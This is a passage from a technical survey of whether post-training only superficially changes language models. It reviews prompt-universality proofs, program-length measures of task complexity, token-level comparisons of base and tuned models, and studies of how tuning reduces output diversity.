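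Duan, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship Between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning*, compared prompting with fine-tuning in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They either put a worked example of sentiment classification in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same example. They compared the final hidden states, the vectors from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. The prompted and fine-tuned models' hidden states had a similarity of about 0.9 to each other and almost none to the original model's. But the similarity stayed high when the example had the wrong label or came from a translation task, so it can't be a precise measure of agreement about the answer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the original's hidden state was also similar to both. The experiment used supervised tuning on a few examples and did not compare output distributions,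 so it provides little evidence about RLHF.

### Transformers that a prompt can program

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in the later paper *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that a prefix can make a suitable attention head approximate any continuous function on a sphere to any desired accuracy. In their construction, each prefix vector stores a sample input and the desired output. A new input attends most to the stored inputs nearest to it, and the head returns a weighted average of their outputs. To map one sequence of *T* vectors to another, *T* + 2 layers are enough. Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, explains that this result is consistent with the earlier theorem, though the two appear to conflict, because attention over the user's text stays fixed and the prefix supplies the function.

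"Pretrained" means only that the weights are fixed in advance. Petrov and colleagues chose those weights by hand and say that training on real data is unlikely to produce such a model. The prefix may also need to be extremely long. For inputs on an eight-dimensional sphere, the smallest case the theorem covers, halving the permitted error multiplies their bound on the prefix's length by 2³⁷⁸, or more than 10¹¹³. The length actually needed may be far shorter.

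*Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) similarly proves that a single finite-size transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that a one-layer attention network with random weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions, given suitable soft prompts. This last result shows why universality is poor evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. If an untrained network can do a task with the right prompt, the information needed for the task must be in the prompt.

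*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several limits on prompts made of real tokens. The proofs assume a fixed transformer and one prompt for all queries in a task, with a length at most polynomial in the length of the answers. For some sets of queries, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers with such prompts. Yu and colleagues say this is compatible with the universality theorems because those theorems use soft prompts or specially constructed transformers.

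A prompt can be too short or too long. The influence of a short prompt fades as the answer grows, so for long enough answers it hardly changes the average loss per token. A very long prompt outweighs the query, so the model gives nearly the same answer to all queries with the same length and last token. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping the prompt's length proportional to the answer's. Their theorems don't establish how long is too long for any particular model.

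The limit on short prompts is also weaker than it sounds. Making a 1,000-token response 900 times more likely adds 6.8 nats to its log-probability, which is less than 0.01 nats per token. A prompt can therefore determine what kind of response the model gives while barely changing the average log-probability per token, especially since its influence is strongest on the first tokens, which shape the rest of the response.

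Yu and colleagues also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Researchers who fail to find a prompt that makes a base model match its tuned version may therefore have missed a better one.

### Prompts, examples and weight changes as programs

If a prompt can carry the whole solution to a task, a fair test of the superficial alignment hypothesis has to count how much information the prompt contains. This is the idea behind the measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose. A task consists of a distribution over inputs and a function that scores each output. Its complexity at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with access to the weights:

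$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The hypothesis then becomes the claim that this length is small for many complex tasks.

No algorithm can compute this minimum in general, but any working program gives an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write theirs in Python and do not count standard libraries. They build them in three ways:

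- A *prompt program* contains a compressed prompt, which it unpacks and places before each question.
- A *data program* contains compressed training examples. When it runs, it unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
- A *weight program* contains the values of a LoRA adapter or of a complete set of new weights.

The model itself compresses the text, using about −log₂ *p*(*s*) bits for a text *s* to which it assigns probability *p*(*s*). The same quantity limits how far a prompt can shift an ideal predictor. Measuring in bits makes it possible to compare quite different methods. For example, researchers have compressed the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per weight. For the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, that is still 3 × 10⁹ bits, about a hundred times the size of the largest fine-tuning dataset in the study.

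Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 on school mathematics problems, English-to-French translation and instructions with checkable rules, such as avoiding commas. The pretrained models initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the mathematics problems. A 545-byte program raised the larger Olmo model's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and longer programs improved it little further. In translation, a 499-byte program raised the smaller Olmo model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. On the instruction task, programs of a few megabytes were enough for all three models to reach their best scores.

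When the researchers plotted the best score against program length, prompts mostly did best at short lengths and data programs generally did best at medium lengths. The longest programs on the curve contained adapters. On the mathematics problems, prompts gave the smaller Olmo model only modest gains, and further improvement required more information. Better prompts might score higher, since the researchers used one handwritten URIAL-style prompt per task and otherwise added examples until a graphics processor ran out of memory.

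Before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score and one of 3.1 megabytes to reach its best instruction score. SmolLM3 needed 6.2 gigabytes for its best mathematics score. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes improved scores only slightly. This suggests that a large part of post-training's effect is to make strong performance possible with a short prompt.

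Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on the instruction task. None of the programs tried on the pretrained model reached those levels. Part of the gain may come from training data, since both models' post-training included examples for these two tasks. Because Olmo 3's post-training included both SFT and RLVR, the results do not isolate the effect of RLHF.

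### What counts as superficial

Critics of the hypothesis argue that if pretraining had already supplied the ability, performance should level off after a little tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute this reading to Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025), who both found that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more training. The reply is that the required program length depends on the target score. A task can need very little information to reach 72% and a great deal to reach 83%, so performance can keep rising even if the first gain required little information.

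That answers the objection to the hypothesis as Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it, but much of what the critics claimed still holds. If the best scores need megabytes or gigabytes, the last part of the improvement is not superficial by this measure. The definition also sets no maximum length for a "short" program and no minimum for a "high" score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to choose these limits and study the whole curve instead. Supporters and critics could therefore agree about every point on the curve and still disagree about whether to call the improvement superficial.

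Another proposal, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues credit to Chen and colleagues (2025), counts knowledge as superficial if adjusting only the model's output layer is enough to use it. Reasoning tasks fail that test. But the programs this method produced were longer and less accurate than the alternatives, and there is no obvious reason to count only knowledge in that simple form as superficial. Program length is a better measure of how much information tuning has to add, but it leaves out other requirements, such as the effort of finding the program and the computation needed to run it.

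It also leaves open whether a prompted base model has the same output distribution as its tuned version, because a program's score is the average of the grades for its individual responses. A varied set of answers can't average higher than the best single answer, so a program that suggests the name Luna for every kitten loses no points for repeating itself.

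## Comparing next-token probabilities on the same text

Next-token probabilities give more direct evidence about output distributions than average scores do. Researchers take a response from the tuned model and compute the probability of each token under both models. They usually find close agreement at a large majority of positions. The two models can still behave very differently, because the base model predicts each token from text the tuned model wrote, and because small differences multiply over a long response.

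### The procedure

The tuned model first writes a complete response to a prompt. For each token in that response, both models then receive the prompt and any response tokens before it, and a program records the probability that each model gives to every possible token at that position. Both models therefore receive the same text at every position, even if the base model would have written a different response.

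One measure of disagreement is the base rank, which is the rank of the tuned model's token in the base model's distribution. Another is the base model's probability for that token. KL and JS divergence compare the two full distributions. Ranks are the easiest to interpret, but they miss some large differences. If the tuned model gives a token a probability of 99% and the base model gives it 40%, the token can rank first in both, even though the base model would usually sample a different one.

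### Words of style and safety

Lin and colleagues used this procedure to test the superficial alignment hypothesis. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version on 1,000 prompts, always using the chat model's greedy response, and sorted its tokens by base rank:

| Group | Base rank | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2 or 3 | 14.5% |
| Shifted | 4 or beyond | 7.8% |

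The base model's top three choices therefore included 92.2% of the chat model's tokens. Across all three 7-billion-parameter pairs, Lin and colleagues reported that 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted, slightly less than these averages imply. The pairs also shared many shifted words, such as "However", "cannot" and "Here", even though two of the three tuned models had no RLHF.

Most of the shifted tokens related to style or safety. "Thank" and "Hello" begin a polite opening, "Here" and "including" introduce a list, and "Remember" begins closing advice. "Sorry", "Instead" and the first part of "apologize" appear in refusals and warnings. Factual words were mostly unshifted. In an answer about the Chihuahua, for example, the base and chat models had the same first choice for the breed's name and for details such as its weight. Lin and colleagues concluded that the knowledge in the answers comes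 from pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches an assistant's language style.

They also found that the models disagree less as the response goes on. The KL divergence fell with position, and after about five tokens the average base rank was below 5. Toward the end, the base model's probability for the chat model's token was close to 1. This is partly because the response acts as a prompt, as in prefilling. The later figures show how well the base model continues an assistant's answer, but are weak evidence of how often it would have begun one.

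A high rate of agreement also doesn't show that two models have similar abilities, since much of any text is easy to predict from what precedes it. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) took responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which had learned to write long chains of thought from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and checked how often a base model with only 1.5 billion parameters had the same first choice of next token. Agreement rose to about 80% early in the response and then fell to about 70%. This is close to the 77.7% for Llama 2 and its chat version, even though the reasoning model is about twenty times the size of the base model.

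In the same experiment, disagreement was most common at the start of sentences, where the reasoning model often wrote words such as "wait", "perhaps" or "alternatively". Disagreement fell from about 40% at the first token of a sentence to about 15% a few tokens later, then rose again at the next sentence. The difference in size is probably not the main cause, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model with similar reasoning training disagreed much less. When Li and colleagues compared an ordinary instruction-tuned model with a base model, disagreement fell and stayed low, as in the earlier study. The decline that Lin and colleagues found may therefore be typical of conversational tuning, but it does not occur with every kind of tuning.

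### What a new output layer cannot copy

If tuning changed only style, a very simple adjustment to the base model should reproduce its effect. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested this by retraining only the output layer of Llama 2, which turns the model's last hidden state into a score for each token. Training reduced the KL divergence from Llama-2-Chat's next-token probabilities to the retrained model's on the same text. They used no outside answers as targets, so that the output layer would learn only what the chat model already did.

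The new output layer was enough to remove toxic and harmful responses entirely, as the chat model's tuning had done. It recovered less of the improvement on school mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether answers are both true and informative:

| Test and model size | Base model | With new output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
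| Mathematics, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

In mathematics, the new layer recovered about 53% of the gain for the smaller model and 62% for the larger one. On TruthfulQA it recovered nearly all of the gain for the smaller model but only two thirds for the larger.

Across 100 test responses, the original base model's next-token probabilities differed most from the chat model's in roughly the first ten tokens. The new output layer brought the KL divergence on those tokens close to zero, but some divergence remained later in the responses. So the large early differences that Lin and colleagues observed are simple to reproduce, but the smaller later ones are harder.

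In one problem from the mathematics test, a single digit that differs late in the response makes the answer wrong. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. Llama-2-Chat adds the item costs of $204, $160 and $330 to get $694. The model with the new output layer follows the same steps in much the same style but gives the total as $894. Given the chat model's response up to that digit, the base model's most likely next token was also 8, where the chat model wrote 6. In a count of shifted tokens, this digit counts the same as a choice between "Here" and "Sure", though it determines whether the answer is right.

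These results are good evidence that tuning changes more than style. They are weaker evidence for Chen and colleagues' interpretation that the remaining differences are all reasoning. The new layer can use only the information in the base model's last hidden state, so it may also fail to copy stylistic choices that depend on the context in a complicated way. The experiment doesn't show whether SFT or RLHF produced the remaining differences.

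### Sparse changes under reinforcement learning

Most of the newer measurements concern RLVR. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with two versions trained on mathematics. One used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and lets the probability of a token rise further in a single update. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter limits. Training raised accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, from about 8% to 45% with DAPO and to 26% with SimpleRL.

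Meng and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each problem and measured the JS divergence between the base and tuned models at every token. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The average was highest at the beginning of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses varied considerably, with isolated large differences throughout. The pattern also appeared in other models and on science questions. When the researchers swapped tokens between the two models, they found that the few positions where the models differed substantially accounted for most of the gain in accuracy.

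Meng and colleagues computed their main figures after truncating the distributions with top-p sampling at 0.7, which makes the models look more alike. If both models give the same token a probability of at least 70%, top-p discards every other token, and the divergence is exactly zero. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, and the base model gives the first 71% while the tuned model gives it 99%, the full distributions diverge by about 0.09 nats, but the truncated ones don't diverge at all. Meng and colleagues repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions and again found near-zero divergence at the vast majority of positions, so truncation does not explain the general result. But they classed a divergence as high only when it exceeded 0.1, so a change from 71% to 99% would still not count as high.

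Even where the divergence was high, training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. At about 30% of these positions, the two models had the same top token. The tuned model's top token was among the base model's top three at over 80% of these positions for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. For *k* of at least 2, the two models' top-*k* lists shared more than 80% of their tokens on average for SimpleRL, and the overlap was slightly lower for DAPO. The base model gave a probability below 1% to only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions, and to almost none of SimpleRL's.

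High-divergence tokens included ordinary function words, terms used in reasoning and parts of equations, so "style" does not describe these changes well. Numerals and operators changed less. The word "the" was among the most common high-divergence tokens, but the models agreed on it nearly everywhere else, so the divergence depended on the word's place in the argument. DAPO also changed some predictions that the base model had been confident about, whereas SimpleRL mainly changed those that were already uncertain.

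Supervised tuning produced much denser changes. Meng and colleagues trained the same base model on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found higher divergence throughout its responses, with more tokens to which the base model had given low probability. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast when they tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on one set of mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On a mathematics test, the average KL divergence per token was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after SFT. On an instruction-following test, it was 0.019 and 0.283. Tokens moved an average of 0.98 places in the ranking after reinforcement learning and 10.6 after SFT.

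In both experiments the SFT examples came from a different model, while reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts. Imitating another model's text is likely to change more tokens than reinforcing some of the model's own, so the contrast may be due as much to the source of the text as to the training method. Some of Huan and colleagues' examples also exaggerate the contrast. For one puzzle, 390 tokens changed rank after SFT and only 15 after reinforcement learning, but these are raw counts, and a longer response has more tokens that can change.

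Later work suggests that whether tuning changes only a few positions depends on the algorithm. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' categories to models tuned for mathematics and reasoning. It found that 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted after SFT, which is close to the result for Llama-2-Chat. Changes after GRPO were much smaller. *Rebellious Student* (2026) likewise found that GRPO stayed near the base model at most positions on 30 problems that the base model seldom solved. RLRT, another form of reinforcement learning, produced high divergence at far more positions. The rewards in both papers depended on correct answers, so the results don't show what share of positions RLHF changes when it follows SFT.

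### What agreement on the same text hides

The bakery problem shows how much the procedure helps the base model. When the base model is given the chat model's correct response up to each token, its top choice for the next token differs from the response at only 15 tokens, and several of these differences are as minor as "solve" instead of "find". When it writes its own response, it adds the three prices per dozen without accounting for the quantities and answers $203. The first difference is at the opening token, where the base model's top choice is a heading instead of the word "To". The comparison counts this as one difference and then continues from the chat model's token, so it doesn't show the mistakes that follow from the base model's own opening.

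For the same reason, text from the tuned model shows little about responses that only the base model gives. A base model might, for example, invent further questions half the time and answer exactly as its tuned version would the other half. If which it does depends only on the first token, the two models give identical probabilities at every later position of the tuned model's responses. At the first position, the base model gives each of the tuned model's tokens half the probability that the tuned model does. The KL divergence from the tuned model to the base model is then only log 2, or 0.69 nats, for the whole response, even though a user would find half of the base model's responses useless.

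High agreement can also conceal a very large difference in the probability of a whole response. Suppose a response has 300 tokens, and the base model is certain of all but twelve, to which it gives a probability of 0.1 each. It agrees with the tuned model at 96% of positions. Yet the probability that it writes this response is

$$0.1^{12} = 10^{-12},$$

or one in a trillion. If the tuned model gives each of the twelve tokens a probability of 0.9, it writes the response 28% of the time.

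Lin and colleagues' percentages lead to an even smaller number. A token that ranks second can have a probability of at most one half, since the token above it is at least as likely, and one that ranks fourth can have at most one quarter. With their average shares, a 200-token response from Llama-2-Chat contains about 29 marginal tokens and 16 shifted ones. Even if the base model were certain of all the others, its probability of producing the response would be at most

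$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{29} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{16} = 2^{-61},$$

which is less than one in 10¹⁸. The same data that show agreement at most positions therefore imply that an unprompted base model would almost never write the chat model's response word for word.

The base model could still write a similar response, because many different strings express the same answer, and the probability of each can be tiny even if their total is large. A long response sampled at random from the tuned model may also be improbable under that model. The distance between the distributions depends on how much likelier the response is under one model than under the other, which token ranks under the base model do not measure.

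KL divergence measures the distance between complete responses if it is summed over the tokens of responses sampled from the tuned model. If Huan and colleagues' lowest average, 0.019 per token, is in nats and runs from the tuned model to the base model, it comes to 5.7 nats over 300 tokens. A typical response would then be about 300 times likelier under the tuned model than under the base model. JS divergences do not add up in this way. Meng and colleagues prove that an exact sum for JS has to weight the two models at each position by how likely each was to have generated the text so far. The share of positions with a JS divergence near zero therefore cannot be converted into a distance between complete responses.

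Because token probabilities multiply, the effect of a prompt also depends on how many of the unlikely tokens it makes more likely. In the example with twelve unlikely tokens, a prompt that raised each one's probability from 0.1 to 0.8 would raise the probability of the whole response from one in a trillion to about 7%. A prompt could plausibly do this if all twelve were matters of style, since the same instructions and examples could affect them all. If it raised only ten to 0.8 and left two at 0.1, perhaps because those two depended on a calculation, the base model would write the response only about once in 900 attempts.

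## Comparing repeated samples: how much variety is lost and of what kind

Researchers sample both models many times on the same prompt and compare the results to find the responses that only the base model gives. The tuned model's responses are nearly always more similar to each other than the base model's are. How much variety is lost depends on the measure used, and users may not miss the lost responses, since many of a base model's responses are useless.

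### Measures of variety

Suppose a model answers "What should I do on a rainy afternoon?" three times, with "Read a book", "Curl up with a novel" and "Bake some bread". These are three wordings but only two ideas, and the common measures treat them differently:

- *Word overlap* is the number of words two responses share, divided by the number of different words in the pair. The first two responses share only "a" out of seven different words, which gives 0.14. The other pairs share nothing, so the average is 0.05.
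- *Distinct n-grams* are the different sequences of *n* consecutive words in the whole set, usually as a share of all such sequences. Here 10 of the 11 single words are different, and so are all eight pairs of neighbouring words. Longer texts naturally repeat more, so researchers often divide the count by the number of distinct sequences they would expect by chance.
- *Embedding distance* uses a separate network that turns each response into a vector, with similar vectors for similar meanings. An ideal network would put the two reading suggestions at a distance of 0 and each of them at a distance of 1 from the baking one, for an average of 0.67.
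- *Logical variety* comes from a classifier that judges whether statements in two responses imply or contradict each other. In one common form the score is 0 if all the responses imply one another, 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions outnumber implications.

The Vendi score converts the similarities into an effective number of different answers. For *n* responses, one puts the similarity of every pair in a table, divides the table by *n* and finds its eigenvalues λ, which add up to one. The score is

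$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The score is 1 if all *n* responses mean the same and *n* if they have nothing in common. With the ideal similarities above, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89, slightly less than 2 because one of the ideas appears twice.

The branching factor comes from token probabilities instead of finished texts. If *H* is the entropy of the complete response in nats and *N* is its length in tokens,

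$$B = e^{H/N}.$$

The branching factor is the effective number of choices per token. A model with four equally likely responses of ten tokens each has a branching factor of 4^(1/10), or about 1.15. Over 100 tokens, even a branching factor of 1.2 gives 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, equally likely responses. Many of those responses could be paraphrases of each other, so the branching factor doesn't show how many different ideas a model offers. EleutherAI's *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in token predictions from variety in complete outputs for a similar reason, and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

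### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models after SFT with the same models after RLHF. One pair summarised Reddit posts and the other followed general instructions. RLHF for the summarisation model used a learned reward model and a KL penalty (β = 0.05). For each of 500 inputs, the researchers drew 16 responses at temperature 1 and measured their variety with distinct n-grams, embedding distance and the logical classifier.

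Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF substantially reduced the variety of responses to the same input. When they took one response to each input and measured variety across the whole set, it also fell on some measures, though by less, so the RLHF models tended to write similar text even when the inputs differed. The RLHF models also wrote better responses than the SFT models, including on unfamiliar material such as news articles after training on Reddit posts.

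Each RLHF model started from the SFT model it is compared with, so the experiment isolates the effect of reinforcement learning from human preferences, which few later studies do. It does not measure how much variety SFT had already removed. That loss could have been considerable for the instruction task, where SFT used responses from text-davinci-003, a tuned OpenAI model.

### The branching factor before and after tuning

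*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) compared Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models with their tuned versions on exam questions, news articles, stories and other tasks, using 50 samples per estimate at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Tuning typically made the branching factor two to five times smaller. At the beginning of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2, leaving almost no variety in how the tuned model's responses started.

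The branching factor also tended to fall as a response went on, in both base and tuned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then declined again. Both kinds of model therefore become more predictable as they condition on their own text. Tuning lowers the starting level and makes the early decline steeper.

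In a public RLHF pipeline tested on story writing, SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Further training with either DPO or PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in much of the early work on RLHF, reduced it to 2.17. SFT thus accounted for about nine tenths of the total fall. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, SFT again had the larger effect, a drop of 42.3% compared with 20.5% for DPO. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. These are case studies of particular recipes, but they make it hard to attribute most of the difference between a base model and its tuned version to reinforcement learning.

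### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras make the most detailed comparison of complete responses. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about values. Each model generated 16 responses to every prompt, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

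The versions other than the base model belong to three lines. The three Think models learned to write long chains of reasoning, first by SFT on about 2.3 million examples from two other models, then by DPO and finally by RLVR. The three Instruct models answer directly and went through the same kinds of training with data from more sources. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. None of the lines used reinforcement learning on human preferences.

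Average embedding distance was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so 16 responses from a tuned model contained the equivalent of fewer than two different answers. The losses at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance and averaged over the tasks, were:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
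|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On average, the Instruct SFT model had already lost more variety than DPO went on to remove, and DPO took the larger share on only six of the 15 tasks. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless describe the Instruct line as collapsing at DPO, which makes more sense given how the developers trained it. Instruct SFT started from the Think SFT model, which had only 38% of the base model's variety. Training on broader data raised this to 62%, and DPO then reduced it to 39%. Further training can therefore widen a narrow distribution again, at least when the new examples are varied enough.

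In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) also found that most of the similarity was present after SFT. They sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests from versions of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 at temperature 1. After SFT, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same request was above 0.7 for most requests, and DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly.

RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but it also changed the model's behaviour much less. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model answered 56% correctly on the first try. Four of the RL-Zero models and two longer-trained versions scored between 50% and 61%, while the final Think model scored 93%. On story prompts, a judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time. RL-Zero's retained variety is therefore only weak evidence that reinforcement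 learning can produce a good assistant without narrowing its responses.

Variety in wording often rose while variety in meaning fell. The final Think model had a higher distinct n-gram score than the base model on 10 of the 15 tasks, but a lower embedding distance on all 15. For stories, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that tuned models express much the same content in varied language. But part of the rise may come from less repetition within each response, because the n-gram score covers all 16 responses together and also falls when a single response repeats itself. A base model that wrote 16 very different stories, each repeating a few sentences of its own over and over, would get a low score.

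Logical variety fell less consistently. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, the Think model kept only 22% of the base model's embedding distance, but its logical score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04. Its responses still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of opinions or inconsistency. The Instruct model kept the same share of embedding distance, but its logical score fell to 0.95.

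Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning made the Think models' answers so similar. They prefilled an empty reasoning section so that the models answered at once. Accuracy fell sharply on hard problems, and they report that variety did not recover on any task. Their scores support this for most tasks but not for summaries. On all three summary tasks, the final Think model's embedding distance roughly doubled, and on Reddit posts it rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, with the share that a judge preferred to the reference summary falling from 38% to 12.5% on Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% on one set of news articles. The extra variety may therefore have come mostly from poor summaries.

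### Whether the missing content was useful

Low variety is a problem only if the missing responses were useful. Lake and colleagues looked for useful content that the base version of Llama 2 produces and the chat version leaves out. They drew five responses from the base model for each response from the chat model. GPT-4 rated how much of each base response the chat model's answer covered, from 1 (everything in the base response was new) to 5 (nothing was new). It separately rated how helpful the base response was. They also measured word overlap between the two responses.

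On both measures, base responses containing a lot of content that the chat model's responses lacked tended to be unhelpful. One was a block of data in a computer format instead of an answer. Helpful base responses mostly contained the same information as the chat model's. Lake and colleagues concluded that tuning had removed little high-quality information.

The correlation is good evidence that much of the base model's variety is noise, but weaker evidence that nothing valuable is missing, because two helpful answers to the same question will share some content just by staying on the subject. GPT-4 also judged both coverage and helpfulness, and it may have rated answers as more helpful when they resembled a typical assistant's. An unusual but valuable answer could then have scored low on both.

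A second experiment used the 434 short controversial questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. For each question, GPT-4 classified five responses from each model as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's responses took one side. The chat model was much more likely to present both sides, and its five responses were more consistent. Prompting the base model with URIAL also made its responses more consistent.

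Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, in which different responses express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which a single response sets out several reasonable views. For example, a base model might answer yes three times and no twice, while the chat model gives the arguments on both sides all five times. A user who asks once learns more from the chat model. But the chat model's responses don't show the balance of opinion found in the base model's, because it could present both sides whether opinion is evenly split or nearly unanimous.

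Putting several answers into one response also makes responses look more alike, even if the model's preferences haven't changed. Suppose there are 12 good things to do on a rainy afternoon, all equally likely. If each response suggests one, two responses match about 8% of the time. If each lists eight, a user sees most of the options in a single response, but any two responses share at least four activities and usually five or six, which is about half of all the activities the two lists name.

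This explanation doesn't work for requests where one response can't combine the alternatives, such as requests for a story. In the Olmo 3 comparison, a judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, while embedding distance fell by 63%. A single reader benefits, but a thousand people using the same prompt will get much more similar stories than they would from the base model.

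A base model's responses may also vary because the prompt leaves unclear what kind of text should follow. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which involved the topics in their test. The tuned model still favoured a particular image for each of four of the five topics, often calling time a river, for example. Prompts alone could also make the base model converge on its preferred answers. Fixing the format, whether by training or by a prompt, therefore removes some of the base model's variety.

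They conclude that SFT can amplify such preferences but not introduce them. Adding a single example with an image the model already favoured raised that image to between 48% and 92% of responses, depending on the topic. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect. But five to seven copies of an equally implausible metaphor made the model adopt it, so the conclusion holds only for rare examples, and real tuning sets can contain the same phrase thousands of times.

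### Variety among correct answers

Where answers can be checked, researchers can remove the wrong ones and measure how much variety is left. Karouzos and colleagues did this for six tasks, measuring the fall in embedding distance first for all 16 responses and then for only the correct ones. The second fall as a share of the first indicates how much of the lost variety is real narrowing and how much is just the removal of mistakes.

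The share was less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 83% on IFEval, which checks instructions such as avoiding commas. For mathematics it was between 57% and 64%. The averages for the base and final Instruct models show how the tasks differ:

| Task | Base, all answers | Instruct, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
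| MBPP (programs) | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 |

Removing incorrect programs eliminates about 70% of the base model's variety on HumanEval. On IFEval, removing incorrect responses eliminates only about 5%, and the Instruct model's correct responses are less than half as varied as the base model's. The MBPP result is less clear because Karouzos and colleagues report that 38% of the loss of variety remains after filtering, but the averages in the table imply about 62%.

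The HumanEval figure is also based on very few correct base answers. The paper gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another. Measuring variety among correct answers requires at least two for the same problem, so the base model's score comes mainly from problems that were easy for it. Those problems may have fewer possible solutions, in which case the comparison understates the narrowing. For IFEval, the comparison may instead overstate the narrowing, because a response counts as correct if it follows the checkable rule, even if it is rambling or unhelpful. Some of the 83% could therefore come from losing answers that a stricter standard would count as poor.

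Lake et al. and Karouzos et al. can both be right because they studied different kinds of loss. Lake et al. asked whether one long answer from the chat model contained the useful points from several base model answers, and for informational questions it mostly did. Karouzos et al. measured how much acceptable answers differ from each other, which can shrink even if every useful fact remains available. The balance between the two kinds of loss depends on how often the base model is wrong, how many good answers the task allows, and whether one response can fit several of them.

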